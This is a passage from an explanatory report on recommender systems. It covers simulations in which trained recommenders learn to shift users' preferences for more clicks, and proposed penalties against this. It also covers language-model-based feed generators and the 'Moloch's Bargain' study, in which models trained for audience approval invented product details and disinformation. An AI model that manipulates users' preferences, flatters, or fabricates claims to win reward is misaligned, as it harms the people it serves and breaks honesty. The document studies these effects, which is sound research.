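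In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a system that, unlike those networks, followed a plan for a particular user. They simulated five users, each with some chance of clicking on posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. The system made 30 recommendations and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Recommendations could influence users in only one way. Each time a partisan user saw a post from the other side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts rose, up to 75%. This rule was loosely based on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

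Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. It then showed left-wing posts for the rest of the session. For the strongly left-wing user, 15 left-wing posts at the maximum click rate would earn about 11 clicks, almost as many as 30 posts at the starting rate. The system did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whom the posts could not influence, what he already liked.

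The tampering brought surprisingly little extra reward. A crude alternative policy, which recommended posts at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept arriving at the tampering policy even though a safer one earned nearly as much reward. The comparison is imperfect, since about three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised its users a little.

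*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) modelled a less specific kind of influence than the 2024 paper. It represented a user's taste as a direction on a circle, which drifted towards whatever would be convenient to like, given what the user expected to see. All users started near the same point. In two regions of the circle, users chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A system trained to maximise engagement over the whole series of choices moved users far from where they started and concentrated them in one narrow region. A short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less strongly.

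### How much of this happens on real platforms

All three demonstrations are simulations in which the researchers built in the influence on users that training then exploited. The 2022 paper acknowledges that it chose a setting in which a planning system would act on the incentive. The results show that standard training methods can find profitable ways to change users' preferences if such ways exist. They don't measure how easily real people's preferences can be changed, or how often the profitable changes are bad.

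In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent to which recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Such measurements are rare, according to Krauth's doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (2022), because an experiment on a large platform can require several engineering teams and may lose the company money, and because outsiders seldom get the data.

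The X experiment is the closest thing to real evidence since then, but the company's published scoring code has no term for later sessions. The shift in opinions was therefore probably a by-product, and not something the system had learned to cause because it paid. (If the company had picked its weights by testing which ones brought people back, selection of the kind Krueger and colleagues simulated could have contributed.)

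There is evidence that a real feed can shift users' preferences, and separate evidence that a simulated feed can learn to do so to increase its reward. No published experiment seems to have shown a real feed learning to do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by comparing the system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. No platform can observe that second set of recommendations, but a rougher test is feasible. A company could train one feed on immediate engagement and another on engagement over several months, assign users to them at random, and later offer both groups the same neutral selection of posts. If the groups then chose differently, optimizing for the longer period would be the likely cause.

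### Remedies, and where they fail

The simplest remedy is to have the system count only near-term results. In the ten-session example, a system that counts only two sessions doesn't shift the man's preferences. But the short-sighted recommender in the 2022 simulation shifted its users' preferences anyway, and short horizons also hide harms that take time to appear. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets a click but later makes the user trust the recommendations less. A system that counts only the immediate click will always choose clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

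It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which one of the two moves loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next turn. A learner trained only on the current turn's score should never make that move. Learners almost never did with ordinary training, but they often did with population-based training. Q-learning also often made the move in 10 of 30 runs from one particular starting point, although it gave future points no weight. This happens because a learner that usually repeats its last move receives the delayed point just as it makes the same move again, and credits the point to the second move instead of the first. Rotating learners through copies of the game, so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves, largely fixed the problem. Rotation did not work in the news simulation.

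A company could instead let the system plan but penalise the shift. For this, the 2022 paper scores every item the user picks three times over and adds the results:

$$\sum_t \left[\, r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}) \,\right]$$

Here $r_t(u)$ is the value of the item picked at time $t$, judged by preferences $u$. These can be the user's current preferences ($u_t$), the user's initial preferences ($u_0$), or the preferences the same user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$), which stand in for "natural" change. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty.

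Suppose that in the ten-session example all the later clicks are on provocative material, which the man would never have clicked on before. Judged by his initial preferences, changing his preferences is worth 0 and leaving them alone is worth 5. If only that penalty applies, with weight $\nu_1$, changing them scores 7.2 in total and leaving them alone scores $5 + 5\nu_1$, so leaving them alone is better whenever $\nu_1$ is above 0.44.

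In the simulation, all three terms had equal weight. The table shows the average total for each user:

| Judged by | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the planning system got the most engagement, but from material that had no value under the users' original preferences. The penalty corrected this, but engagement fell by 30%, to less than the short-sighted system achieved. The paper describes this as "slightly lower engagement", though few companies would consider the drop slight.

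The penalty also requires predicting preferences that nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. When they used this network both to train and to evaluate the recommenders, it ranked the systems correctly. Its estimate of the penalised system's total was close, at 15.15 against a true value of 15.52. But it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17 when the true value was 3.36, so it greatly overrated the system that most needed flagging.

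The baseline is also imperfect, because a month of random posts is not the same as a month without a recommender, and boredom with those posts may change a user's tastes too. The penalty also applies to changes that benefit the user. Carroll and colleagues accept this out of caution, since they could not define a good shift and could only list a few kinds that seemed safe.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the system's gain from shifting preferences instead of penalising the shift. Today's recommendations affect later clicks partly through the user's preferences and partly in other ways, such as by bringing the user back through good service. The proposed objective excludes the effect through preferences. It calculates future reward as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have under some default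 action. In the ten-session example, the provocative session is then worth 0 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 clicks, less than the 5 from leaving the man alone. The system can still adapt to changes it was not optimising for. If he grows angrier after losing his job, it will recommend what he now clicks on.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in Krueger's news simulation. It slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Users in that simulation come to like whatever they see, so a recommender that matches their tastes also strengthens those tastes, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The remedy therefore protects people only if their preferences can withstand unintended influence. If the provocative session had earned 0.6 clicks by itself, the system would have chosen it for those clicks alone, and the man would still have changed.

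The calculation is also difficult because, beyond a single step, no experiment can show how much of an effect came through the user's preferences. Designers therefore need a simulation or extra assumptions. One shortcut is to model the user's initial preferences and reward the system for satisfying those modeled preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who later took up politics of their own accord would then keep getting a feed based on their old preferences.

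### Whose preferences should count

These remedies would also discourage a recommender from changing preferences in ways most people would welcome, such as teaching someone to like jazz. Suppose Ana finds jazz dull, but after some exposure she loves it and listens most evenings. Ben has no interest in gambling, but after some exposure to betting videos he bets most evenings and says he enjoys it. Both cases could have the same numbers as the ten-session example, with one wasted session followed by nine lively ones. Most people would be pleased for Ana and worried about Ben, but nothing in the state, the actions or the reward distinguishes the two cases.

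Carroll and colleagues make the same point in 2024 with a system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. If one keeps the numbers and tells a different story about them, the influence can look desirable. They compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences judge what happens. Applied to Ana and Ben, the objectives give these results:

| Preferences that judge each moment | Result for jazz and betting |
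|---|---|
| Those the user has at that moment | Encourages both |
| Those the user ends up with | Encourages both |
| Those the user started with | Discourages both |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Discourages both, unless the taste would have developed anyway |
| Those the user has at that moment, with any departure from natural change forbidden | Rules out both |
| Those the user has now, counting only the present step | Gives no reason to invest in either |
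| One set that the designer treats as correct | Depends on the set |
| All sets the user could come to have, each of which must prefer the result to having no system | Rules out both |

Only a set of preferences that someone has singled out as correct, such as the user's informed preferences, can separate the two cases.

There is a decent argument for trusting the later self's judgment, since Ana could not judge jazz before she had learned to hear it, and the later Ana is the one who spends her evenings listening to it. But the later self is also a product of the recommender's influence. If a system is evaluated only by whether the later self approves, it can succeed by changing the user into someone who does. Language models trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter for a similar reason.

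The earlier self has at least not been subject to this particular influence, although years of previous feeds may well have shaped it. Deferring to it creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot user who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A system that followed his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is. Periodically updating the system's model of his preferences might help the poet, but it would not help Ben, who would now ask for more betting videos.

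The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In their conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes, and Ana's jazz, as described so far, fails too. But suppose that Ana still finds jazz dull and would like to enjoy it. Both versions of her could then favour the lessons, whereas the earlier Ben presumably had no wish to become a gambler. This seems the most promising way to tell the two cases apart, but the system would have to ask users which tastes they would like to acquire, because clicks don't reveal this. This test would still give the wrong answer for the therapy user, who doesn't want to lose the patterns of thought that harm him.

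Ben's gambling would be easier to judge if he regretted his bets every morning. His considered preferences might then never have changed. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, his impulsive self would be overruling his reflective one, and a survey the next day could detect this. The case is harder if Ben is sincerely content. Someone who believes in objective goods could still say that he is worse off if he has lost his savings and his friends through betting. On the informed-preference account, whether he is worse off depends on whether he would have agreed at the start, knowing how things would turn out. Both verdicts rely on a standard other than what he now wants, and somebody has to choose that standard.

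Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective will settle such cases, but are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A friend who plays Ana a jazz record can ask whether she minds, and usually gains nothing if she listens for longer. A recommender trained on clicks has no such safeguards unless its designers add them.

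## How language models are built into recommenders

Most recommenders have represented an item mainly as an arbitrary number linked to a log of who clicked on it. Language models, and systems built like them, can also use the content of posts and videos, and in some apps they now produce the recommendations themselves. The companies that have made this change report that people spend more time on their feeds.

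### From scoring items to generating them

Recommenders usually score a list of candidate items. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with generative recommenders, which produce the identifier of the item to show without scoring a list of candidates. They generate the identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

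Recommenders built on language models usually represent each item with a semantic ID, a short code made of tokens from a small fixed vocabulary. Similar items tend to share their first tokens. If each item had its own token instead, the vocabulary would have to grow with every new item. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has billions of videos and constantly gets new ones, so its model would need billions of tokens and would have to keep adding more.

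The *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) explains how Kuaishou makes these codes. A model that handles both pictures and text turns a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into vectors. Further training moves the vectors of two videos closer together if the same people tend to like both, so the vectors reflect a video's audience as well as its content.

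A procedure called residual quantization then turns each vector into a code. It finds the nearest of 8,192 reference points, records that point's number as the first token, and subtracts the point from the vector. It repeats this on the remainder with a second set of reference points, then on what is left with a third.

Suppose a single number describes each video, and each set has only three reference points:

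- 0, 5 and 10 for the first token
- −2, 0 and 2 for the second
- −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the third

A video at 7.3 is nearest to 5, the second point in the first set, which leaves 2.3. That is nearest to 2, the third point in the second set, which leaves 0.3. That is nearest to the third point in the third set, so the video's code is 2-3-3. A similar video at 7.0 gets 2-3-2, and a very different one at 0.4 gets 1-2-3. With 8,192 points in each set, there are about 550 billion possible codes.

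### Predicting the next code

OneRec represents a user's history as a sequence of videos. Each entry combines the video's identifier, author, tags and length with how long the user played it and whether they liked, commented on or disliked it. The model takes in the last 20 videos, 256 that the user engaged with strongly, and a compressed version of a history that can run to 100,000 videos.

Given the history $h$, the model assigns a probability to each possible first token, then to each second token given the first, and so on:

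$$P(s_1,s_2,s_3 \mid h) = P(s_1 \mid h)\,P(s_2 \mid h,s_1)\,P(s_3 \mid h,s_1,s_2).$$

Take a user who has been watching cooking videos and some football. The table shows three of the codes the model could produce.

| Code | What it stands for | First token | Second | Third | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-2-7 | cooking, bread, sourdough | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.198 |
| 5-8-1 | cooking, noodles, ramen | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
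| 9-3-4 | football, goals, last night's match | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.288 |

Choosing the likeliest token at every step selects the sourdough video, because the cooking token is the likeliest first token, but the match video is likelier overall. To find it, the system has to keep several partial codes at each step, a method called beam search. Keeping two is enough here, since 5-2 (0.33) and 9-3 (0.32) are both kept after the second step. Kuaishou generates 512 candidates for each request.

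A generator can also produce a code that belongs to no video, because there are far more codes than videos. After one round of reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes OneRec generated matched no video. The team added a reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95%.

In its initial training, the model learns to give a high probability to videos that the old recommender showed users. The OneRec paper notes that a model trained only this way cannot do better than the system it imitates. OneRec therefore adds a second training stage, in which the model generates recommendations and a reward scores them.

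### The systems in use

By mid-2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's two main apps, at 10.6% of the older pipeline's running cost. Its successor, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025), cuts computation by 94% because it uses almost none on re-encoding the history. This allowed the team to train models with up to 8 billion parameters, though the one they tested in the feed had 1 billion. *PIT* (2026), a paper on a newer way of assigning codes, names OneRec-V2 as Kuaishou's production baseline.

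Larger models predicted better, but with diminishing returns. The reported losses imply that the smallest model typically gave the exact code of the next video a probability of about 1 in 45,000, and the largest about 1 in 14,000. The curve the team fitted to these results levels off at around 1 in 12,000, so even a vastly larger model trained on the same data would not do much better.

*PLUM* (2025) describes how YouTube instead started from a language model, trained it further on user behaviour and on text linked to semantic IDs, and then fine-tuned it to generate the semantic IDs of videos to recommend. YouTube has launched the system, its first neural recommender to work without a huge table of vectors learned separately for each item.

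Meta's design, HSTU, introduced in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues, 2024), is a network for processing long histories of user actions, intended as an alternative to the transformer. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a newer version that saves computation by processing 3,072 entries of the history in some layers and only 512 in others. It is unclear how much the special architecture contributes. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) compared an ordinary transformer with an HSTU model about 1.5 times its size and found similar results.

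X has only partly adopted generative recommendation. Its Grok-based model processes the user's history as a sequence but still scores candidates. This helps outsiders because the weights stay separate from the predictions, so X can publish the weights. In a generator, much of the weighting happens during training, so someone who obtained the finished model could not simply read the weights from it.

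### What companies report about time spent

In July 2026, Meta said that Instagram's newest recommendation systems were better at predicting what people would watch next, and that this had increased time spent in the app (Mehrotra, 2026, *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*). People may have stayed longer because the videos became more interesting, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, rather than because the app became harder to quit, as the headline suggests.

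The engineering papers give more detail. These are their main results from randomised tests on live users:

| Upgrade | Length of test | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Older Kuaishou system to OneRec | 1 week | Time in app +0.54% (main app), +1.24% (Kuaishou Lite) |
| OneRec to OneRec-V2 | 1 week | Time in app +0.47% (main app), +0.74% (Kuaishou Lite) |
| HSTU to its newer version | 30 days | A consumption measure +4.11%; two top-line measures +0.22% and +0.04% |

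According to *FlashEvaluator* (2026), another Kuaishou paper, the company's 400 million daily users spend an average of more than two hours a day on the platform. An extra 0.54% of two hours is 39 seconds. That is very little for one person, but if every user stayed that much longer, the total would be more than 4 million extra hours a day.

The first row of the table overstates what generation achieved. On its own, the generator only matched the old system's time in app (+0.01% and +0.06%), and likes and follows fell by 2% to 3%. The gain came when a reward model picked the best of the generated videos. Part of it also came from fresher recommendations, because OneRec replaced the ones left over from earlier requests that the old system showed at busy times. Compared with users whose old system also computed every recommendation afresh, the gains were 0.20% and 0.55%, less than half the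 headline figures.

In the last row, "consumption" covers measures such as watch time and completed videos, while "top-line" covers measures such as visits and daily users. People watched noticeably more but hardly visited more often. We would expect this if the videos became harder to stop watching but didn't make the app more worth opening. The evidence for that is weak, though, because a service that already reaches billions of people every day has little room to grow.

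All these figures are company claims. Random assignment makes them fairly credible as measurements of time spent, but the companies choose which tests to publish, and outsiders cannot rerun them. In the HSTU comparison, another team checked predictive accuracy but not the effect on users. No independent experiment seems to have isolated how a better predictor affects the people using a feed.

On Kuaishou, a 0.1% change in time spent counts as statistically significant. For someone who uses the app two hours a day, that is about seven seconds. Neither OneRec report says whether users were glad to have spent the extra time on the app.

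### New posts, interests in words, and reasoning

A conventional system has little basis for recommending a newly uploaded video, since nobody has clicked on it. A semantic ID helps because it can be computed from the video's content. If a baker uploads a first video about sourdough, it gets an ID close to those of existing sourdough videos, and the model has already learned who watches those. Hou and colleagues list this "cold-start" problem among those that generative models could ease.

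Kuaishou's results show that a system with this ability won't necessarily use it. The team reported that the first OneRec improved exposure for new videos. But when OneRec-V2 handled all of a test group's requests, views of new videos were 44.7% lower in the main app and 36.7% lower in Kuaishou Lite than with the first version. The team calls this drop a critical challenge. Cluster density, apparently a measure of how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. In the same test, likes, comments and other interactions rose by about 10% to 31%. Users might not miss the new videos in the short term, but people who upload them would have less reason to continue, and a short test would not measure that effect.

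Language models can also describe a user in words. *Align³GR* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025), another Kuaishou system, assigns codes to users as well as to items. The model learns to predict a user's code from a written profile and to reconstruct the profile from the code. A user could in principle read and correct a written profile, but not a list of several hundred numbers. The paper uses the profiles only to improve recommendations, though.

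Language models can also reason in words before they recommend. If someone who watched camping videos in spring has moved on to tents and stoves, the model might infer that they are planning a trip and choose a video accordingly. The *OneReason Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2026) acknowledges that such reasoning gave no significant advantage in Kuaishou's two earlier attempts. The team suspected that the models had never properly learned what the item codes meant, and that the examples of reasoning they were trained on were poorly structured.

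OneReason addresses both problems. Training first links codes to descriptions in words, then teaches the model to connect items, trace how an interest develops, and recommend on that basis. But reasoning still made results worse when reinforcement learning covered videos, live streams, advertisements and shopping together. It helped only when the team trained a separate model for each area and then merged them. The team reports that with this method, the reasoning mode beats direct answers across its benchmarks. Training on reasoning examples also improved the direct answers in several areas, so part of the benefit may not require the model to reason when it makes a recommendation.

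Written reasoning could make a feed easier to audit, because an auditor could check whether the reasoning mentions a user's loneliness or debts. But the reasoning counts as good here if it leads to the items the user engages with next. An explanation can meet that standard without being the real cause of the recommendation, and even an accurate one might show only that the user can't resist videos of arguments.

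### What engineers mean by "alignment"

The word "alignment" appears often in these papers, usually without reference to user welfare. Ye and colleagues use it at three levels of their system, and the OneRec team adds another.

| Term | What the engineers fit to what |
|---|---|
| Token-level alignment | Codes to the content of items and to patterns of shared interest |
| Behaviour-level alignment | A language model's output to the sequences in users' logs |
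| Preference-level alignment | Recommendations to what users liked, as opposed to what they ignored or disliked |
| Industrial scenario alignment | Recommendations to company needs, such as advertising revenue or exposure for new videos |

Of these, preference-level alignment comes closest to user welfare, but Ye and colleagues describe its goal as matching "user interests and business objectives", as if these never conflicted. What counts as a preference also depends on the reward. The first OneRec used a neural network to produce a single score $p$ for each user and video. Training compares $p$ with every logged reaction at once, where $y_a$ is 1 if the user took action $a$ and 0 if not:

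$$L = -\sum_a w_a \left[\, y_a \log p + (1-y_a)\log(1-p) \,\right].$$

The OneRec team presents this as a personalised replacement for the hand-tuned weighted sum. But if one takes the formula as written and works out which $p$ gives the lowest expected loss, the answer is

$$p^* = \frac{\sum_a w_a\,P(a \mid u,i)}{\sum_a w_a},$$

which is the conventional ranking score divided by a constant. The predictions are personal, as they were in older systems, and people at Kuaishou still choose the weights.

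In OneRec-V2's section "Preference Alignment with Real-World User Interactions", the reward depends mainly on playing time. The system compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played others of similar length. The top quarter of views in each training batch count as positive, a tap on "dislike" counts as negative, and the system ignores everything else. Comparing videos of similar length avoids favouring long videos, as counting raw seconds would. But if someone meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for three hours, the videos they played longest would still count as their preferences.

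The team also ran a useful comparison in which the model's design stayed the same and only the reward changed. One version used the score built from many reactions, and the other used playing time. These are the changes in the main app relative to the first OneRec:

| Measure | Reward from many reactions | Reward from playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
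| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

Time in the app rose about equally across versions, but one version led to far more commenting and forwarding. The fifteen percent increase in comments may or may not be good for anyone, depending on what people wrote.

### A better predictor with a different score

Better prediction can help users up to a point and then hurt them. Suppose a feed must choose one of three videos, and it picks the one it expects the user to watch longest. The user would watch the dull video for 5 seconds, and it is worth nothing to them. They would watch the useful one for 40 seconds, and it is worth 2. They would watch the compulsive one for 50 seconds but regret it, so it is worth −1.

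| Predictor | What it shows | Average seconds | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the videos apart | Any of the three | 31.7 | 0.33 |
| Recognises the dull one | Useful or compulsive, equally often | 45 | 0.5 |
| Perfect | The compulsive one | 50 | −1 |

Watch time rises with every improvement, but the value to the user rises and then collapses. A company therefore can't infer from a history of helpful upgrades that the next one will help too. The example doesn't show that Instagram's users are worse off, because both measures would keep rising if no video were compulsive. If the same perfect predictor ranked videos by their value to the user, it would pick the useful one every time.

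Kuaishou has changed a reward in this way to serve its own goal of limiting content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. The OneRec team found that, without filtering, the system gave these accounts much more exposure. The team set a target share for their videos and reduced the reward for them whenever their share exceeded the target. Exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. The team only had to change the reward, whereas in the older pipeline engineers would have patched one stage after another.

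Any quality that a model can recognise in a post could be added to the reward in the same way. This makes it more practical to rank posts by the values they express, or to follow users' own written instructions. Being able to change the reward easily also carries a risk. The OneRec-V2 paper lists letting the model "directly optimize its long-term value" as a direction for future work. Depending on how that value is defined, this could discourage clickbait, but a recommender that plans further ahead can also earn more reward by changing its users' preferences.

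## Feeds and advertisements made of generated content

A feed that only selects content is limited to what already exists, even if a different video would keep a particular user watching longer. A system that can also write advertisements or produce videos can search for new items that score highly.

### Making the item that scores highest

Suppose an advertiser's average ad gets 20 clicks per 1,000 views, and the click rates of different ads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. If the advertiser has a model write ten ads and keeps the best, it can expect about 26 clicks. If the model writes a thousand, the best should get about 33. Each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

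The advertiser can do better by training the model on the results. The model writes ads in pairs, and the advertiser shows them to people and records the clicks. The advertiser trains the model on the ad from each pair that got more clicks, and the model writes the next batch. On average, the better of two random ads gets 2.3 more clicks than the average ad, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. If the model learned to write ads as good as the winners and as varied as before, the average number of clicks on its ads would rise by that much every round.

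| Method | Clicks per 1,000 views |
|---|---|
| One ad | 20 |
| Best of 10 | 26 |
| Best of 1,000 | 33 |
| Average ad after 6 rounds of training | 34 |
| Average ad after 10 rounds of training | 43 |

Real loops are slower because training on winners tends to make the output more alike, which leaves less variation to select from, and because many of the comparisons are decided by chance. An advertiser has to show each ad about 21,000 times to have an 80% chance of telling one with a click rate of 2.4% from one with 2.0%, at the usual 5% significance level.

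A large feed also has less to gain than an advertiser with a handful of ads. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a billion posts is about 6 SD above the average, slightly higher than the average generated item after ten perfect rounds (5.6 SD). But only about nine posts in the billion would be as good as that generated average, and a user can scroll through nine posts in a few minutes. The generator could keep producing items at that level all evening. (Real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out, and no platform scores every post for every user.)

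### Creators, platforms and single users

Creators already learn from what spreads. Generative models let one person try hundreds of variants and see which ones spread, without any help from the platform beyond its usual ranking.

If the platform itself generates items for everyone, it has much better data because it can show each variant to thousands of people and train directly on their reactions.

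Running the loop on one user's reactions is much harder. By Narayanan's figures, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok sees roughly 350 videos a day, so a single comparison like the one above would take about four months. Watch time is more informative than clicks and would shorten this, but the system would still have to rely mostly on a model of how similar people react. A generator that searches for items with high predicted scores will then also find some that score well only because the prediction is wrong.

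Some of what is needed to make personal content already exists. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, from July 2026, describes an image generator that follows users' instructions and draws on Instagram for social context.

### Feeds with no human footage

Meta opened Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) describes opening the app straight into an endless stream of videos, including a breakdancing mouse, a tidal wave and Jesus handing out fish. The mouse video had 1,000 likes and 12 comments, most of which made no sense.

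By February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, citing "strong early traction". The company shared no specific figures for Vibes, according to El Balad's *ميتا تطلق تطبيقا جديدا لفيديوهات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. It reported that content generation in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year, but Social Media Today points out that people had no simple way to make AI videos there until Vibes arrived. Users can make a video from scratch or remix one from the feed. Meta planned to limit the number of free videos and charge for more.

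OpenAI's rival app, Sora, launched on September 30, 2025, and let people scan their faces and appear in generated videos. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), OpenAI had to crack down on videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. after their families and an actors' union protested. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and the product has been unavailable since April 26, according to a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) page. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company may bring it back.

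Meta has extended the idea to games. Its app Pocket, launched in July 2026, lets people describe small games for an AI to build, and has a social feed of what others have made (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). It reached the US in August (Bonk, 2026, *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available*).

In all three apps, users decide what to make. The apps therefore test whether people want to watch synthetic material, but provide little evidence of how people would respond to videos that a company had optimised for watch time.

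### Advertising

Generating content, measuring how users respond, and using the results to generate more suits advertising better than entertainment. An ad is short and cheap to vary, and clicks or purchases soon show whether it worked. Meta already gives advertisers tools that generate images or replace the background of a product photo. It labels images that advertisers create or substantially edit with these tools, though it says the label may appear in the ad's menu.

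A label that discloses how an ad's picture was made doesn't show whether the product looks like the picture or does what the text promises. Unless the company tracks returns and complaints, it counts a sale as a success even if the buyer regrets it. Training an ad generator on sales therefore rewards exaggeration wherever it increases sales.

### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models trained this way become less honest. They used two small open-weight language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, on three tasks:

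- writing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics
- writing campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates
- writing social media posts about news articles

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The model then trained on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new cases per task, and had GPT-4o check the messages for faults.

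These are the results for the version that learned from comments. A model that had not improved would win 50% of comparisons.

| Fault | Qwen: comparisons won | Qwen: faulty messages | Llama: comparisons won | Llama: faulty messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch misrepresents the product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
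| Campaign statement is populist | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Post contains disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Post encourages unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The product description for a watch case did not mention its material. The original model's pitch did not mention it either, but the trained model's pitch called the case "soft and flexible silicone". In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain".

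The sales results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The "6.3% increase in sales" it reports comes from comparisons of sales pitches, not actual purchases. After one training run, Llama's new pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with its old ones. The abstract pairs this result with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise comes from the other run. In the run with the 56.3% win rate, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

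The 14% rise amounts to about four more faulty pitches out of 1,024, from 23 to 27. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and twice it found 26 faulty pitches both before and after training. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without winning more customers.

The rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, is much better supported, and all three checks agreed closely. But the same training made Llama's posts more accurate, and the paper does not explain why.

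El and Zou repeated all their experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama's faulty pitches rose from about 25 to 37, a clearer increase than before. Populism rose again in both models, but on average, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can evidently make a model less truthful, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

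Training may have encouraged the invented silicone because the simulated customers saw only the two pitches. A made-up detail could appeal to them as much as a real one, and nothing in the training rewarded truth. Real shoppers can read reviews and return products, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people might penalise fabrication. A simulated audience may also prefer text that resembles its own style.

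To check this, the researchers showed real people pairs of descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is almost exactly the simulated result. The simulated shoppers' preferences therefore roughly matched people's, at least for this model and task. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and never found out whether it was accurate.

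The gains are also much smaller than in the ideal loop. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, winning 56% of comparisons corresponds to an improvement of about 0.2 SD, compared with 0.56 SD for a perfect round. A company with larger models, real customers and many rounds of training might achieve much larger gains, but this experiment doesn't show whether deception would increase along with them.

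When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on campaign statements, the company's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable safeguard against training for sales or social media engagement.

### Messages fitted to one person

The models in that experiment wrote for a whole audience. It is easy to overestimate how much more persuasive a message would be if it were written for one person. Suppose an energy company has two messages for a new tariff, one about saving money and one about the climate. Half of its customers are thrifty and half are environmentally minded.

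| Message | Thrifty customers who switch | Green customers who switch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving money | 12% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Climate | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Each customer gets the matching message | 12% | 10% | 11% |

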